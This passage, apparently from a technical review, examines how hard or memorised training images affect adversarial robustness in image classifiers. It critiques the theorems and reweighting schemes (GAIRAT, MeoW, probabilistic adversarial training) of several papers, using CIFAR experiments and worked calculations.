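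Another problem is that leaving out all 5,000 images at once removes any that might have helped the model with each other, such as two cars photographed from the same odd angle. Feldman's score avoids this by removing one image at a time. Lee and colleagues considered that score but found it impractical because one full training run took them 47 hours. A separate run for each of the 5,000 images would take about 27 years on the same hardware.

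A control that needs less computation would split the hardest 5,000 images at random into two halves. One would train a model on the other 45,000 images plus one half, test it on the unseen half, and compare its score with the 0% scored by the existing model, which trained on neither half. Both models would be tested on the same images, so the way those images were selected couldn't explain a difference in score. If the new model fitted the first half perfectly and still scored zero on the second, the case for pure memorisation would be strong. If its score rose, training on some hard images would help a model classify others. Replacing 2,500 easier images from the same classes with the hard half would also keep the size and class balance of the training set fixed.

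### Training on hard images alone

Another of Lee and colleagues' tests avoids this circularity because it measures accuracy on the ordinary test set. They trained models on only the 10,000 hardest or only the 10,000 easiest images, with several attack budgets:

| Training budget | Standard accuracy, easiest (%) | Standard accuracy, hardest (%) | Robust accuracy, easiest (%) | Robust accuracy, hardest (%) |
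|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.46 | 77.60 | – | – |
| 2/255 | 75.66 | 45.47 | 62.00 | 22.54 |
| 4/255 | 69.65 | 32.17 | 51.51 | 9.04 |
| 8/255 | 61.63 | 19.92 | 39.56 | 8.68 |

Without an attack, the model learned almost as much from the hard images as from the easy ones. With the full attack budget, the model trained on hard images had a robust accuracy of 8.68%. This is lower than the 10% a model would score by labelling every image a cat, since a tenth of the test images are cats and no attack could change its answer.

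The hard set contains far more animals than vehicles, but that imbalance did little damage in training without attacks, so it probably isn't the main cause of the collapse.

The results for smaller budgets fit less well with the claim that hard images are only memorised. At 2/255, the model trained on hard images reached 22.54% robust accuracy, more than twice what a constant answer would get, so some of what it learned from those images carried over to new ones under a weak attack. Whether the model can learn from an image therefore seems to depend on the budget.

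### Shuffling the labels of hard images

If a model learns something about robustness from hard images, it should matter whether their labels are correct. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving the hardest 5,000 images random labels from the start of training. Robust accuracy in the table is measured under Adaptive Auto Attack at the end of training.

| Training method | Labels of the hardest 5,000 | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
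|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | Original | 86.82 | 46.07 |
| Plain adversarial training | Random | 82.31 | 45.67 |
| TRADES | Original | 84.83 | 46.69 |
| TRADES | Random | 82.11 | 46.15 |

With plain adversarial training, random labels lowered standard accuracy by 4.51 points but robust accuracy by only 0.40 points. When the researchers shuffled the labels of the easiest 5,000 images instead, robust accuracy declined throughout training.

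This is the most convincing of the three tests. The way the researchers selected the images doesn't determine the result, and leaving the images out gave higher robust accuracy than training on them with either correct or shuffled labels. By the end of training, correct labels on hard images did almost nothing for robustness. They may still have helped earlier, since Liu and colleagues found that hard images helped if training stopped early. Some of the hardest images may also have had wrong or doubtful labels originally, in which case shuffling them would do little further harm.

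### Why memorising rare images can help

Feldman argues that classifiers need to memorise in order to be accurate. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed in different settings. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, which gives the data a long tail. In a training set of $n$ images, many of the rare subpopulations appear exactly once.

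Suppose a training set of 50,000 images contains a single photograph of a kiwi. If kiwis also make up about one in 50,000 new images, memorising that this one is a bird may correct the model's answer on all of them. If kiwis are far rarer, memorising it gains almost nothing. One photograph isn't enough to determine which is true, so the model does best by memorising all such images. Each gain is tiny, but there are enough rare kinds of image for the gains to add up.

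Feldman's theorem puts a price on not doing so. In his basic model, the expected error is at least

$$\mathrm{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{number of one-off images not fitted}],\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest error that any algorithm could achieve and $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation. The quantity $\tau_1$ is the frequency one should expect of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once.

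His example has $n=50{,}000$ images and 50,000 subpopulations, with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the images, or 8,500, are the only ones from their subpopulation, and failing to fit one of them lowers accuracy by about $0.47/n$. A model that guesses their labels among ten classes gets nine-tenths of them wrong, which lowers accuracy by $8{,}500\times0.9\times0.47/50{,}000$, or about seven percentage points.

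Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the idea on real networks in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They found that networks memorise outliers and mislabelled images, but also images that significantly improve accuracy on similar-looking test images. Zhou, Ma and Ge found in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) that memorising rare features separately can also help a model classify new combinations of them. They showed this in a linear model and in experiments with neural networks on simple data. Both benefits concern standard accuracy.

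### Does the benefit carry over to robust accuracy?

Feldman's argument depends on what he calls coupling: the model's prediction on one member of a subpopulation tends to carry over to the others. Robust accuracy needs stronger coupling, because resistance to attack has to carry over along with the label. Adversarial training trains the model to label every version of the kiwi photograph within the perturbation budget "bird". A second photograph of a kiwi will usually lie far outside that region, so the model may classify it correctly and still be easy to fool.

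Xu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100. They called a training image atypical if its memorisation score in ordinary training was above 0.15, which was true of about 40% of the images. They then found the test images on which accuracy fell by more than 0.15 when one particular atypical image was left out of the training set. This comes close to the control described earlier, because it tests whether fitting an unusual image helps on a similar new one, using pairs where it does help in ordinary training.

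During adversarial training, a ResNet-18 fitted nearly all the atypical training images without an attack and about 80% of them under attack. Accuracy on the matching test images rose gradually to about 40% without an attack but stayed around 10% under PGD. Their separate comparison of two checkpoints from plain adversarial training shows what the later fitting gained and lost:

| Accuracy on CIFAR-100 test images (%) | Most robust checkpoint | Checkpoint with highest standard accuracy |
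|---|---|---|
| Atypical, unaltered | 29.5 | 40.1 |
| Atypical, under PGD | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Typical, unaltered | 90.6 | 88.3 |
| Typical, under PGD | 59.0 | 51.0 |
| All, under PGD | 27.4 | 21.9 |

Accuracy on unaltered atypical images rose by 10.6 points, so the model learned something from the atypical training images. Under attack, accuracy rose by only 0.6 points on atypical images and fell by 8.0 points on typical ones. Robust accuracy on atypical images is low partly because these test images were chosen to be hard, but that doesn't explain why it hardly changed while accuracy on the unaltered versions rose. Giving vulnerable images extra weight didn't help much either. In the same comparison, GAIRAT reached 8.2% accuracy on atypical images under PGD.

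To test whether atypical images reduce accuracy on typical ones, Xu and colleagues adversarially trained new models on all the typical images plus none, a fifth or all of the atypical ones. The ResNet-18 had 92% standard accuracy and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images when trained without atypical images, but 85% and 44% when trained with all of them. Ordinary training showed no such drop, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise just because a model trained only on typical images is specialised for them.

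They suggest that the harm comes from atypical images that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. A model that memorises the plate's features may confuse real apples with plates. As evidence, they report that the average "cosine distance" between the model's internal representations of different classes fell from 0.66 to 0.59 as they added atypical images, which would mean the classes had become more alike. However, the formula they print is for cosine similarity, so the fall would mean the classes had become less alike. That would fit better with Wei and colleagues' finding that overfitted models rely less on features shared between classes.

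Theoretical results are mixed on whether memorisation has to reduce robustness. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) gives conditions under which any classifier that perfectly fits wrong labels is vulnerable to attack. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that a standard linear model can overfit without harming its predictions on unperturbed data and still be vulnerable. But Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that a linear classifier can fit noisy training data and remain close to optimal under attack. Their classifier is trained against the attack, unlike Hao and Zhang's, and the result requires a moderate attack budget. Lee and colleagues' models likewise learned more from hard images when the budget was small. However, results about linear models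 may not apply to deep networks.

Memorising only the useful images would help, but a high memorisation score can't identify them. Unusual images with valid labels and mislabelled images both tend to score highly, and *APEX* (2026) cites a warning against grouping them together. According to *SoK* (2023), the two kinds are statistically indistinguishable during training. Feldman argues for memorising both to improve standard accuracy because they can't be told apart. If Xu and colleagues are right, the same uncertainty is a reason against memorising them when the goal is robust accuracy, since even the valid unusual images add little robustness and some make the model worse at typical ones.

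## Why would hard examples do more damage under attack?

Removing hard images helps robustness more when the training attack is stronger, so hardness and attack strength seem to worsen each other's effects. Liu et al. and Lee et al. offer theorems that give some good reasons why a model would learn less from hard examples than from easy ones. The theorems are weaker at explaining why an attack during training would widen that difference, and they barely address the effect of giving an example more or less weight.

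### A linear classifier on noisy data

Liu and colleagues start with logistic regression, which multiplies each input value by a coefficient, adds up the results and predicts a class from the sign of the total. Each input has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The attacker can move an input up to a distance $\epsilon$ in any direction, which limits the total length of the change rather than the change to each pixel. The best attack on any example is to move it straight towards the decision boundary.

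Liu and colleagues prove that if some linear classifier can get every training example right even under attack, gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the closest training points. (Their proof needs a convex loss. The loss they print isn't convex, but the usual logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-z})$, is.) Only the closest points determine this boundary, and they also have the highest loss, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the hardest examples determine what the model learns. The GAIRAT paper uses the same fact, in an argument from support vector machines, as a reason to favour those examples.

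In this model, the attack moves every training point closer to the boundary by the same distance, so the boundary that was best before the attack is still the best. Adversarial training and ordinary training therefore converge to the same classifier, and an attack can do damage only at test time.

To compare hard and easy data, Liu and colleagues use a mixture of several Gaussian components. In component $k$, the two classes have their centres on opposite sides of the true boundary, each at a distance $r_k$ from it, and every example has random noise added in every direction. A small $r_k$ means a weak signal, so the examples are hard. The model trains on examples from one component, $l$, and faces test examples from all of them. If the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training examples, the robust test error is, with high probability,

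$$R(r_l,\epsilon)=\sum_k p_k\,P\big(Z> r_k\,g(r_l)-\epsilon\big)$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $p_k$ is the share of test examples from component $k$. The factor $g$ measures how well the learned direction matches the true one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. It is larger after training on easier data, because the noise then has less influence on the learned direction.

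For example, suppose all the test examples have $r=3$, and that $g$ is 0.5 after training on hard data and 0.9 after training on easy data:

| Attack budget $\epsilon$ | Error after hard data (%) | Error after easy data (%) | Gap (points, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 0.3 | 6 |
| 1 | 30.9 | 4.5 | 26 |
| 2.1 | 72.6 | 27.4 | 45 |
| 3 | 93.3 | 61.8 | 32 |

An attack with a budget of $\epsilon=1$ makes the gap about four times as wide. The gap keeps growing until $\epsilon$ reaches 2.1, halfway between $3\times0.5$ and $3\times0.9$, then shrinks because both classifiers are failing.

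Liu and colleagues state that a larger budget always widens the gap, as long as the training data remains separable under attack. But their proof also needs $\epsilon$ to be smaller than $r_k g$ for every component, which in the example means smaller than 1.5. This condition requires the model to classify more than half of the new examples in every component correctly under attack. They say this follows from separability, but a linear classifier with more dimensions than examples can separate its training set by fitting the noise and still do badly on new data. The condition may well fail for the hardest real images, since Lee and colleagues' model scored 0% on the hardest images it hadn't trained on.

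The theorem also applies only to inputs with very many dimensions. For a training set of 10,000 images, it requires more than 930,000 values per image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, which is enough for about 70 training images. In as many dimensions as the theorem requires, the maximum-margin boundary is, with high probability, equally far from every training point. All the examples then determine the boundary, rather than only the hardest ones. The hard and easy training sets differ only in how strong their signal is.

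Adding hard data to easy data may help even if hard data is worse than the same amount of easy data. In a simpler classifier, the direction is the average of the training inputs, with the sign reversed for those labelled $-1$. Adding as many hard examples as there are easy ones raises the total noise by a factor of $\sqrt2$. The direction improves if the total signal grows by more than that, which happens when $r$ for the hard examples is more than about 41% of $r$ for the easy ones. This would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that hard images improve robustness if training stops early.

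### Why fitting noisy labels makes a model steep

Liu and colleagues' second theorem covers nonlinear models and uses the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a model's output can change as its input changes. They argue that fitting hard examples forces this constant up, which allows a small change to the image to change the output more.

Hardness here means $\sigma^2$, the variance that remains in the label once the input is known. For a given kind of input, $\sigma^2$ is 0.64 if the label is $+1$ 80% of the time and $-1$ otherwise, and 0.04 if the label is $+1$ 99% of the time. The theorem assumes that within each component of the data, a function that changes slowly has almost the same value for most inputs. Such a function can't match labels that vary at random from one input to the next, so a model that fits those labels must change quickly somewhere.

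The theorem gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that increases with

$$\gamma=\sigma^2+h^2-C$$

Here $C$ is the model's mean squared error on attacked training examples. Among all models that fit the training set at least this well, $h$ is the smallest distance by which the attack can move the output both up and down on any training example. The bound applies only if $\gamma$ is not negative.

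This helps explain why the damage comes late in training. Suppose a model trains on both kinds of example, and early on its error is 0.02 on the easy ones and 1 on the hard ones. Ignoring $h$, $\gamma$ is then 0.02 for the easy examples and negative for the hard ones, so the hard examples don't contribute to the bound. Later, when both errors have fallen to 0.01, $\gamma$ is 0.03 for the easy examples and 0.63 for the hard ones. The overall bound is the largest of the components' bounds, so by then the hard examples normally determine it.

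For a fixed training error, the attack budget affects $\gamma$ only through $h$. Liu and colleagues conclude that a larger budget raises the bound, but their definitions allow only a small increase. The model's output must lie between $-1$ and $1$. If an attacker can move it by $h$ in both directions, the output before the attack must be at least $h$ away from the label, and the attacker can push it to at least $2h$ away. The squared error is then at least $4h^2$ on every training example, so $h^2$ can't exceed $C/4$. When $C$ is 0.01, the attack adds at most 0.0025 to a $\gamma$ of about 0.63. The theorem therefore supports the claim that fitting noisy labels makes a model steeper, but not that a stronger training attack makes the problem much worse.

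A simpler calculation does show such an effect. Suppose two training points with opposite labels are a distance of 3 apart, and the model's output has to go from $-1$ at one to $1$ at the other. In ordinary training, the output can change over the whole distance. With an attack budget of 1, it has to stay at the correct value within a distance of 1 of each point, so it must make the same change over a distance of 1, which is three times as steep. If the points are 10 apart, the available distance shrinks from 10 to 8, and the output has to be only 1.25 times as steep. An attack therefore makes examples near the boundary much harder to fit but has little effect on those far away. This is close to Dong, Liu and Shang's suggestion that the regions an attacker can reach from low-quality images of different classes overlap.

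### Measuring the steepness

Liu and colleagues also measured how steep ResNet-18 models became when trained on only easy, random or hard CIFAR-10 images. Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant of such a network isn't feasible, so they estimated upper bounds on it:

| Training budget | Easiest images ($\times10^4$) | Random images ($\times10^4$) | Hardest images ($\times10^4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
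| 2/255 | 5.91 | 28.98 | 72.42 |
| 4/255 | 6.06 | 79.96 | 117.60 |
| 8/255 | 14.54 | 93.63 | 567.24 |

The bound for the hardest images is 12 times the bound for the easiest at the smallest budget and 39 times at the largest. When Liu and colleagues instead limited the total length of the change to an image, the ratio was between 18 and 22 and did not rise steadily with the budget. The bound for a model trained on all the images was close to that of the model trained on easy images early in training and close to that of the model trained on hard images at the end, which fits their theorem.

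These numbers are only weak evidence about robustness, though. The theorem gives a lower bound and the measurements give upper bounds, so the true constant could be anywhere in between. The upper bounds are also extremely loose. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 of them by 8/255 moves an image a distance of 1.74, and even the bound for the model trained on easy images would then allow its output to change by about 250,000.

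The Lipschitz constant also depends on the scale of the raw class scores, which can change without affecting any decision. The theorem avoids this problem by limiting the output to between $-1$ and $1$, but the raw scores of a ResNet-18 have no such limit. The bound rose even during training on the easiest images, where there was no robust overfitting, so a rising bound isn't enough to make robustness decay.

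### Larger gradients for hard examples

Lee and colleagues give a different explanation, based on how strongly each example affects the parameter update. In their first model, a linear classifier correctly classifies two examples at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from the boundary. The closer example is the hard one. If the inputs have about the same length, the size of each gradient is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class. An attack moves both examples closer to the boundary by $\epsilon$.

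With a budget of 1, the attack raises $1-p$ from 0.27 to 0.50 for a hard example at distance 1 and from 0.018 to 0.047 for an easy one at distance 4. The difference between them grows from 0.25 to 0.45. Lee and colleagues prove that the attack increases this difference if $\epsilon$ is below the average of the two distances, which is 2.5 here. Beyond that point, strengthening the attack shrinks the difference, as in the Gaussian example. Lee and colleagues also measured error-vector norms on CIFAR-10 and found a much larger increase for hard images.

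But the ratio of the hard example's gradient to the easy one's falls, from 15 before the attack to 10.5 afterwards. In this model, an attack always lowers that ratio, because the easy example's gradient grows by a larger factor. An update adds up the gradients of all the examples, so the ratio measures each one's contribution better than the difference does. By that measure, the attack increases the easy example's share of the influence. The theorem also doesn't show that a large gradient is harmful, since a model needs one to learn from a useful example too.

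### A feature that works only in training

Lee and colleagues' second model has memorisation built in. Normal examples have one strong feature with an average value of $\eta y$ and many weak ones with an average of $\beta\eta y$. The attack budget lies between $\beta\eta$ and $\eta$, so on average an attack can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. Hard examples have the same weak features, but in place of the strong one they have a "memorisation feature", with strength $\eta$ on the training examples but only $\beta\eta$ on new hard examples. This feature is zero for normal examples.

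Lee and colleagues calculate that adversarial training on $m$ normal and $n$ hard examples gives the weak features no weight, and gives the strong feature and the memorisation feature coefficients in the ratio $m:n$. The coefficients must form a unit vector, so adding hard examples shrinks the coefficient on the strong feature. From this they derive that hard examples always make the model less accurate on new normal examples, with or without an attack.

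This conclusion depends on a constant $b$, the bias, which the model adds to its total before taking the sign. The robust accuracy on new normal examples is

$$P\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}\,\mathcal{N}(\eta-\epsilon,1)+by>0\right)$$

where $\mathcal{N}(\eta-\epsilon,1)$ is a normal variable with mean $\eta-\epsilon$ and variance 1. If $b=0$, the fraction in front changes the size of the total but never its sign. Robust accuracy is then the same for any number of hard examples. The proof in the appendix assumes that $b$ isn't zero, but the training objective a few lines earlier doesn't include a bias at all. Nothing else in the model gives a reason for one, as the two classes are equally common and mirror images of each other.

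The effect is tiny even when the bias is substantial. With $\eta=2$, $\epsilon=1$ and $b=0.5$, adding 5,000 hard examples to 45,000 normal ones lowers robust accuracy on normal examples from 81.23% to 81.20%. The theorem's mechanism could hardly explain the 2.74 points that Lee and colleagues gained by removing the hardest 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

The results for new hard examples have the same problem. Lee and colleagues prove that training on more hard examples raises standard accuracy and lowers robust accuracy on new ones. But if $b=0$, both accuracies stay constant once the training set contains one hard example. Robust accuracy is then below 50% only because they assume that an attack can reverse the memorisation feature on new examples. They also derive that hard examples raise overall standard accuracy if $n^3\le\beta m^3$, which would match the trade-off they observed, but this effect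 is proportional to $b^2$, so it also disappears when $b=0$.

The remaining assumption is that hard examples can't teach a model anything about robustness. Lee and colleagues argue that this must be true given their experiments. They reason that if hard images had features that survive an attack, a model trained on the other images would classify some of the hard ones correctly. They also reason that if hard images had only weak features, a model trained on them couldn't fit them under attack. The first step doesn't account for features that survive an attack but are rare. For example, if only a few images show a car from directly above, the shape of its roof might be a robust feature that a model can't learn from the rest of the training set.

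### What do the theorems imply for weights?

All of these theorems compare training sets that contain different examples or different numbers of them. They can therefore bear on removing an example, which is the same as giving it a weight of zero, but not directly on giving it a weight of 0.5 or 3. For a linear classifier on separable data, fixed positive weights make no difference in the end. Once the model classifies an example correctly with a large margin $z$, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-z}$. Multiplying it by a weight $\omega$ gives

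$$\omega e^{-z}=e^{-(z-\log\omega)}$$

so the weight has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\log\omega$. Even a ratio of 22,000 between two weights, the most extreme in GAIRAT's standard formula, is worth only 10 units of margin. Training keeps increasing the margins without limit, so a fixed difference matters less and less, and the classifier approaches the same maximum-margin boundary as it would without weights.

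This can take a very long time. Suppose two examples have weights of 10 and 1, each depends on its own coefficient, both coefficients start at zero, and the loss at margin $z$ is $e^{-z}$. After training for time $t$, their margins are $\log(1+10t)$ and $\log(1+t)$. The first margin is 3.5 times the second at $t=1$, 1.5 times at $t=100$, and still 1.17 times at $t=1{,}000{,}000$.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton report a similar fading in deep networks under importance weighting, another name for reweighting. In their experiments, weights had a large effect early in ordinary training, but after enough epochs, most weight ratios between 1:256 and 256:1 gave results indistinguishable from those of equal weights. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021), Xu, Ye and Ruan attribute the fading to gradient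 descent's bias towards large margins.

GAIRAT's weights also change during training, which the argument above doesn't cover. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the theory to weights that change at first and then settle. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is training with equal weights.) In its proof, once the weights settle, the training errors shrink by at least a constant factor at each step. When a model fits every example exactly, the weights no longer have any effect because there are no errors left to weight.

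Weights can have a lasting influence if training stops before their effect fades, or if something keeps the margins from growing. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, limits the margins in this way. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the influence of the weights, while dropout, another common way to limit overfitting, did not. In the example with two coefficients, adding a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the square of each coefficient makes the margins settle at fixed values. With the same weights, the final ratio between the margins is about 1.3 if $\lambda$ is 0.0005 and 1.8 if it is 0.05, so the effect of the weights depends on the strength of the penalty. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, also partly restores the effect of the weights.

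The third possibility is that the model can't fit all the examples. The weights then determine which errors it makes, however long training lasts. This seems especially relevant to adversarial training, because a larger attack budget makes the training set harder to fit. The weights' effect would probably fade more slowly than in ordinary training, although these studies did not test that.

In the experiments by Kanai and colleagues, GAIRAT's weights still had an effect at the end of training, when its average margin was far smaller than that of plain adversarial training. The convergence results therefore don't show that weighting is pointless in practice. They do suggest that giving a hard example a small positive weight will often only delay when the model fits it, so how well such a scheme works may depend heavily on when training stops.

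## Do schemes that favour easy examples beat schemes that favour hard ones?

Schemes that favour easier or more typical images beat GAIRAT and MAIL under AutoAttack, but nobody has shown that they beat gentler schemes that favour hard images. Most successful schemes of either kind gain less than three percentage points. How well a scheme works seems to depend more on which part of the loss it weights, and on whether every image keeps some influence, than on which images it favours.

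### Weighting by the probability of the true class

Since Liu and colleagues blame hard images for robust overfitting, they tried giving those images less weight. They weight each image's loss in proportion to $p$, the probability the model assigns to the true class after the attack. An image with $p=0.9$ gets 45 times the weight of one with $p=0.02$.

Cross-entropy pulls the other way, because its gradient factor is $1-p$. If the update treats the weight as a constant, the two multiply to give $p(1-p)$:

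| True-class probability after the attack | Gradient factor without weights | Gradient factor with weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The scheme therefore favours images with middling probabilities over the easiest ones. An image with a probability of 0.2 has almost twice the influence of one at 0.9, and images below 0.1 or above 0.9 have less influence than either.

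The weight needs to stay constant during the update. If the gradient also passed through the weight, the model would be minimising $-p\log p$, which is zero at both $p=1$ and $p=0$. For any image with $p$ below about 0.37, the model could then lower its loss by assigning even less probability to the right answer.

Liu and colleagues tested the weights in fast adversarial training, which stores the change found for each image and starts the next epoch's attack from it, so one attack step per epoch is enough. A wide network trained this way on CIFAR-10 for 38 epochs reached 46.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.48% without weights. But the 44.48% comes from the RobustBench leaderboard rather than their own run, so other differences in training may explain some of the gap. Softer, adaptive training targets did much better than weights in the same setting, reaching 51.17%.

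They also used the weights to fine-tune an ordinary adversarially trained network on additional data. Five epochs of plain adversarial training raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.01% to 55.49%, and their method raised it to 56.99%. However, their method also adds a term that penalises differences between the predictions before and after the attack, which could explain its whole advantage over plain adversarial training. In the ResNet-18 experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues, TRADES, which has a similar term, beat plain adversarial training by 3.2 points under AutoAttack without weighting examples.

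### Weighting by how typical an image is

A low true-class probability doesn't show whether an image is unusual or just a common kind of image that the model hasn't learned yet. Jianfu Zhang, Hong and Zhao (2023), in *Memorization Weights for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, proposed a scheme called MeoW that tries to measure typicality directly. They start from the evidence that memorising rare images improves standard accuracy but can harm robustness, so they treat the unaltered and attacked versions of an image differently:

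1. Take the features that the network computes just before its class scores.
2. Find the nearest of 2,048 stored prototypes, and call the distance $d$. The prototypes move during training towards features that occur often.
3. Multiply the loss on the attacked version by $e^{-d/10}$.
4. Multiply the loss on the unaltered version by $e^{d/10}$, using that version's own distance.

The more unusual an image is, the less it counts when the model learns to resist attacks and the more it counts when the model learns ordinary classification. As the distance rises from 5 to 15, the first weight falls from 0.61 to 0.22 and the second rises from 1.65 to 4.48. The images with the highest weights for resisting attacks show whole frogs and trucks against simple backgrounds, while those with the lowest include oddly coloured frogs and trucks that look like toys.

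MeoW updates its prototypes using only images that the model misclassifies, with or without an attack, so the prototypes represent common kinds of mistakes. An attacked image gets a high weight if it resembles many other failures, which means that a "typical" image isn't quite the same as an "easy" one. The scheme may be favouring common kinds of hard images over rare kinds, which would make sense if a model can learn from the common kinds but only memorise the rare ones.

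MeoW greatly reduced the late decline in robustness, at least under PGD. In plain adversarial training of a small residual network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under twenty-step PGD fell from 52.81% at the best checkpoint to 45.30% at the last. With MeoW, it fell from 55.07% to 54.61%. MeoW also made the decline much smaller on CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

The comparison with plain adversarial training doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because MeoW also adds a loss on unaltered images, with a coefficient of 0.2 against 0.8 for the loss on attacked images. TRADES is a better baseline because it already includes a loss on unaltered images. But the published formulas still shift the balance towards standard accuracy, because the weight on the attack term can't exceed one and the weight on the other term can't fall below one. This shift would normally reduce robustness, so it probably doesn't explain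 why MeoW improved it.

Jianfu Zhang and colleagues report that MeoW withstands the rescaled-score attack better than earlier weighting schemes, but they left attacks designed specifically against MeoW to future work.

### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

Andi Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, use a weight of $e^{-\beta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss on the attacked image. Because $\ell=-\log p$, this is the same as

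$$e^{-\beta\ell}=p^{\beta}$$

Liu and colleagues' scheme is thus the special case $\beta=1$. With the weight held constant, the gradient factor is $p^\beta(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=\beta/(1+\beta)$. A larger $\beta$ therefore moves the emphasis towards easier images:

| $\beta$ | Weight at $p=0.9$ divided by weight at $p=0.02$ | Probability at which an image has most influence |
|---|---|---|
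| 0.001 | 1.004 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 45 | 0.50 |
| 10 | about $3\times10^{16}$ | 0.91 |

The weights come from a sampling argument. The method draws changes to an image at random, with harmful ones more likely, instead of looking for the single worst change. The weights then correct for this preference. Andi Zhang and colleagues prove that if the method drew many changes to one image and corrected fully, the update would approach the one from training on plain random noise, so the weights would cancel the attack completely.

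In practice, the method draws only one change per image and compares the weights across a batch of different images, so the weights penalise whole images instead of particular changes to them. Andi Zhang and colleagues warn that a large $\beta$ would cause "catastrophic weight collapse", in which hard images get weights near zero and the model trains almost entirely on the easiest images in the batch. GAIRAT has the opposite problem, because it can put nearly all the weight in a batch on one vulnerable image.

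To avoid the collapse, they recommend a small $\beta$, such as 0.001. But at that value the weights are nearly equal, since an image at $p=0.02$ gets 99.6% of the weight of an image at $p=0.9$. If the experiments used a similar value, the weights are unlikely to have caused the reported differences.

Those differences are also inconsistent. The weights are meant to improve probabilistic robustness, the chance that a model still classifies an image correctly after a random change. At the largest scale of change tested, adding the weights to PGD training raised this measure from 58.99% to 62.21% for a wide network on CIFAR-100, but lowered it from 77.03% to 75.97% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Adding them to training with a one-step attack raised a wide network's accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 42.63% on CIFAR-10. A jump that large looks more like one training run failing and the other succeeding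 than like the effect of nearly equal weights. The results include no measure of variation between runs.

Probabilistic robustness is also much easier to achieve than worst-case robustness. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with the full method had a probabilistic robustness of 80.62% but only 32.53% accuracy under PGD. Ordinary PGD training gave 77.03% and 45.80%, so the method gained 3.6 points against random changes and lost 13.3 against an attacker. The loss came from the way the method generates its training examples, not from the weights, because the same method without the weights scored 32.15% under PGD.

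This trade-off may help a model facing random disturbances, but it would not help one facing an attacker. Andi Zhang and colleagues report results for PGD and C&W but not for AutoAttack, so their method can't be compared with the others here.

### Favouring vulnerable images without dropping the rest

Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, still favour vulnerable images, but they think GAIRAT and MAIL went wrong by almost eliminating the influence of the others. They were also concerned about differences between classes. They cite earlier work in which an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 17% on cats and 59% on ships, although an ordinary network classified both well. Their weight for an image $x$ with label $y$ and attacked version $\tilde{x}$ is

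$$w=\alpha\,e^{-\gamma p_y(x)}\cdot\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x})\big)+b$$

The exponential is large when the model is unsure of the true class even without an attack. The KL divergence, as in MART, is large when the attack changes the prediction a lot. The constant $b$ sets a minimum weight, which keeps every image in training.

The settings depend on the loss. Plain adversarial training uses $\alpha=7$, $\gamma=10$ and $b=0.007$. TRADES, where the weight multiplies only the consistency term, uses $\alpha=8$, $\gamma=3$ and $b=1.6$. For example, a vulnerable image might have a true-class probability of 0.3 before the attack and a divergence of 0.5, while a safe image might have a probability of 0.95 and a divergence of 0.2. The vulnerable image would get roughly 25 times the weight of the safe one in plain adversarial training, but only 1.9 times in TRADES.

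In plain adversarial training, the weights again raised accuracy under PGD but barely changed it under AutoAttack. On the wide network WRN-34-10, accuracy rose from 54.45% to 59.82% under 100-step PGD, but only from 51.90% to 51.94% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack accuracy also barely changed on SVHN and CIFAR-100. The floor and the divergence prevented the collapse seen with GAIRAT, but the model was no more robust than one trained with equal weights.

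An experiment with ResNet-18 shows what the separate parts contribute:

| Weight on cross-entropy | PGD, 100 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.58 | 47.92 |
| Exponential factor only | 54.50 | 45.48 |
| Divergence only | 51.17 | 47.95 |
| Both, without the floor | 57.20 | 47.32 |
| Both, with the floor | 56.42 | 48.21 |

The exponential factor, the part that most directly favours hard images, raised accuracy under PGD by 2.9 points when used on its own but lowered it under AutoAttack by 2.4 points. Fakorede and colleagues conclude that giving vulnerable images extra weight can help but that relying on them too heavily is harmful.

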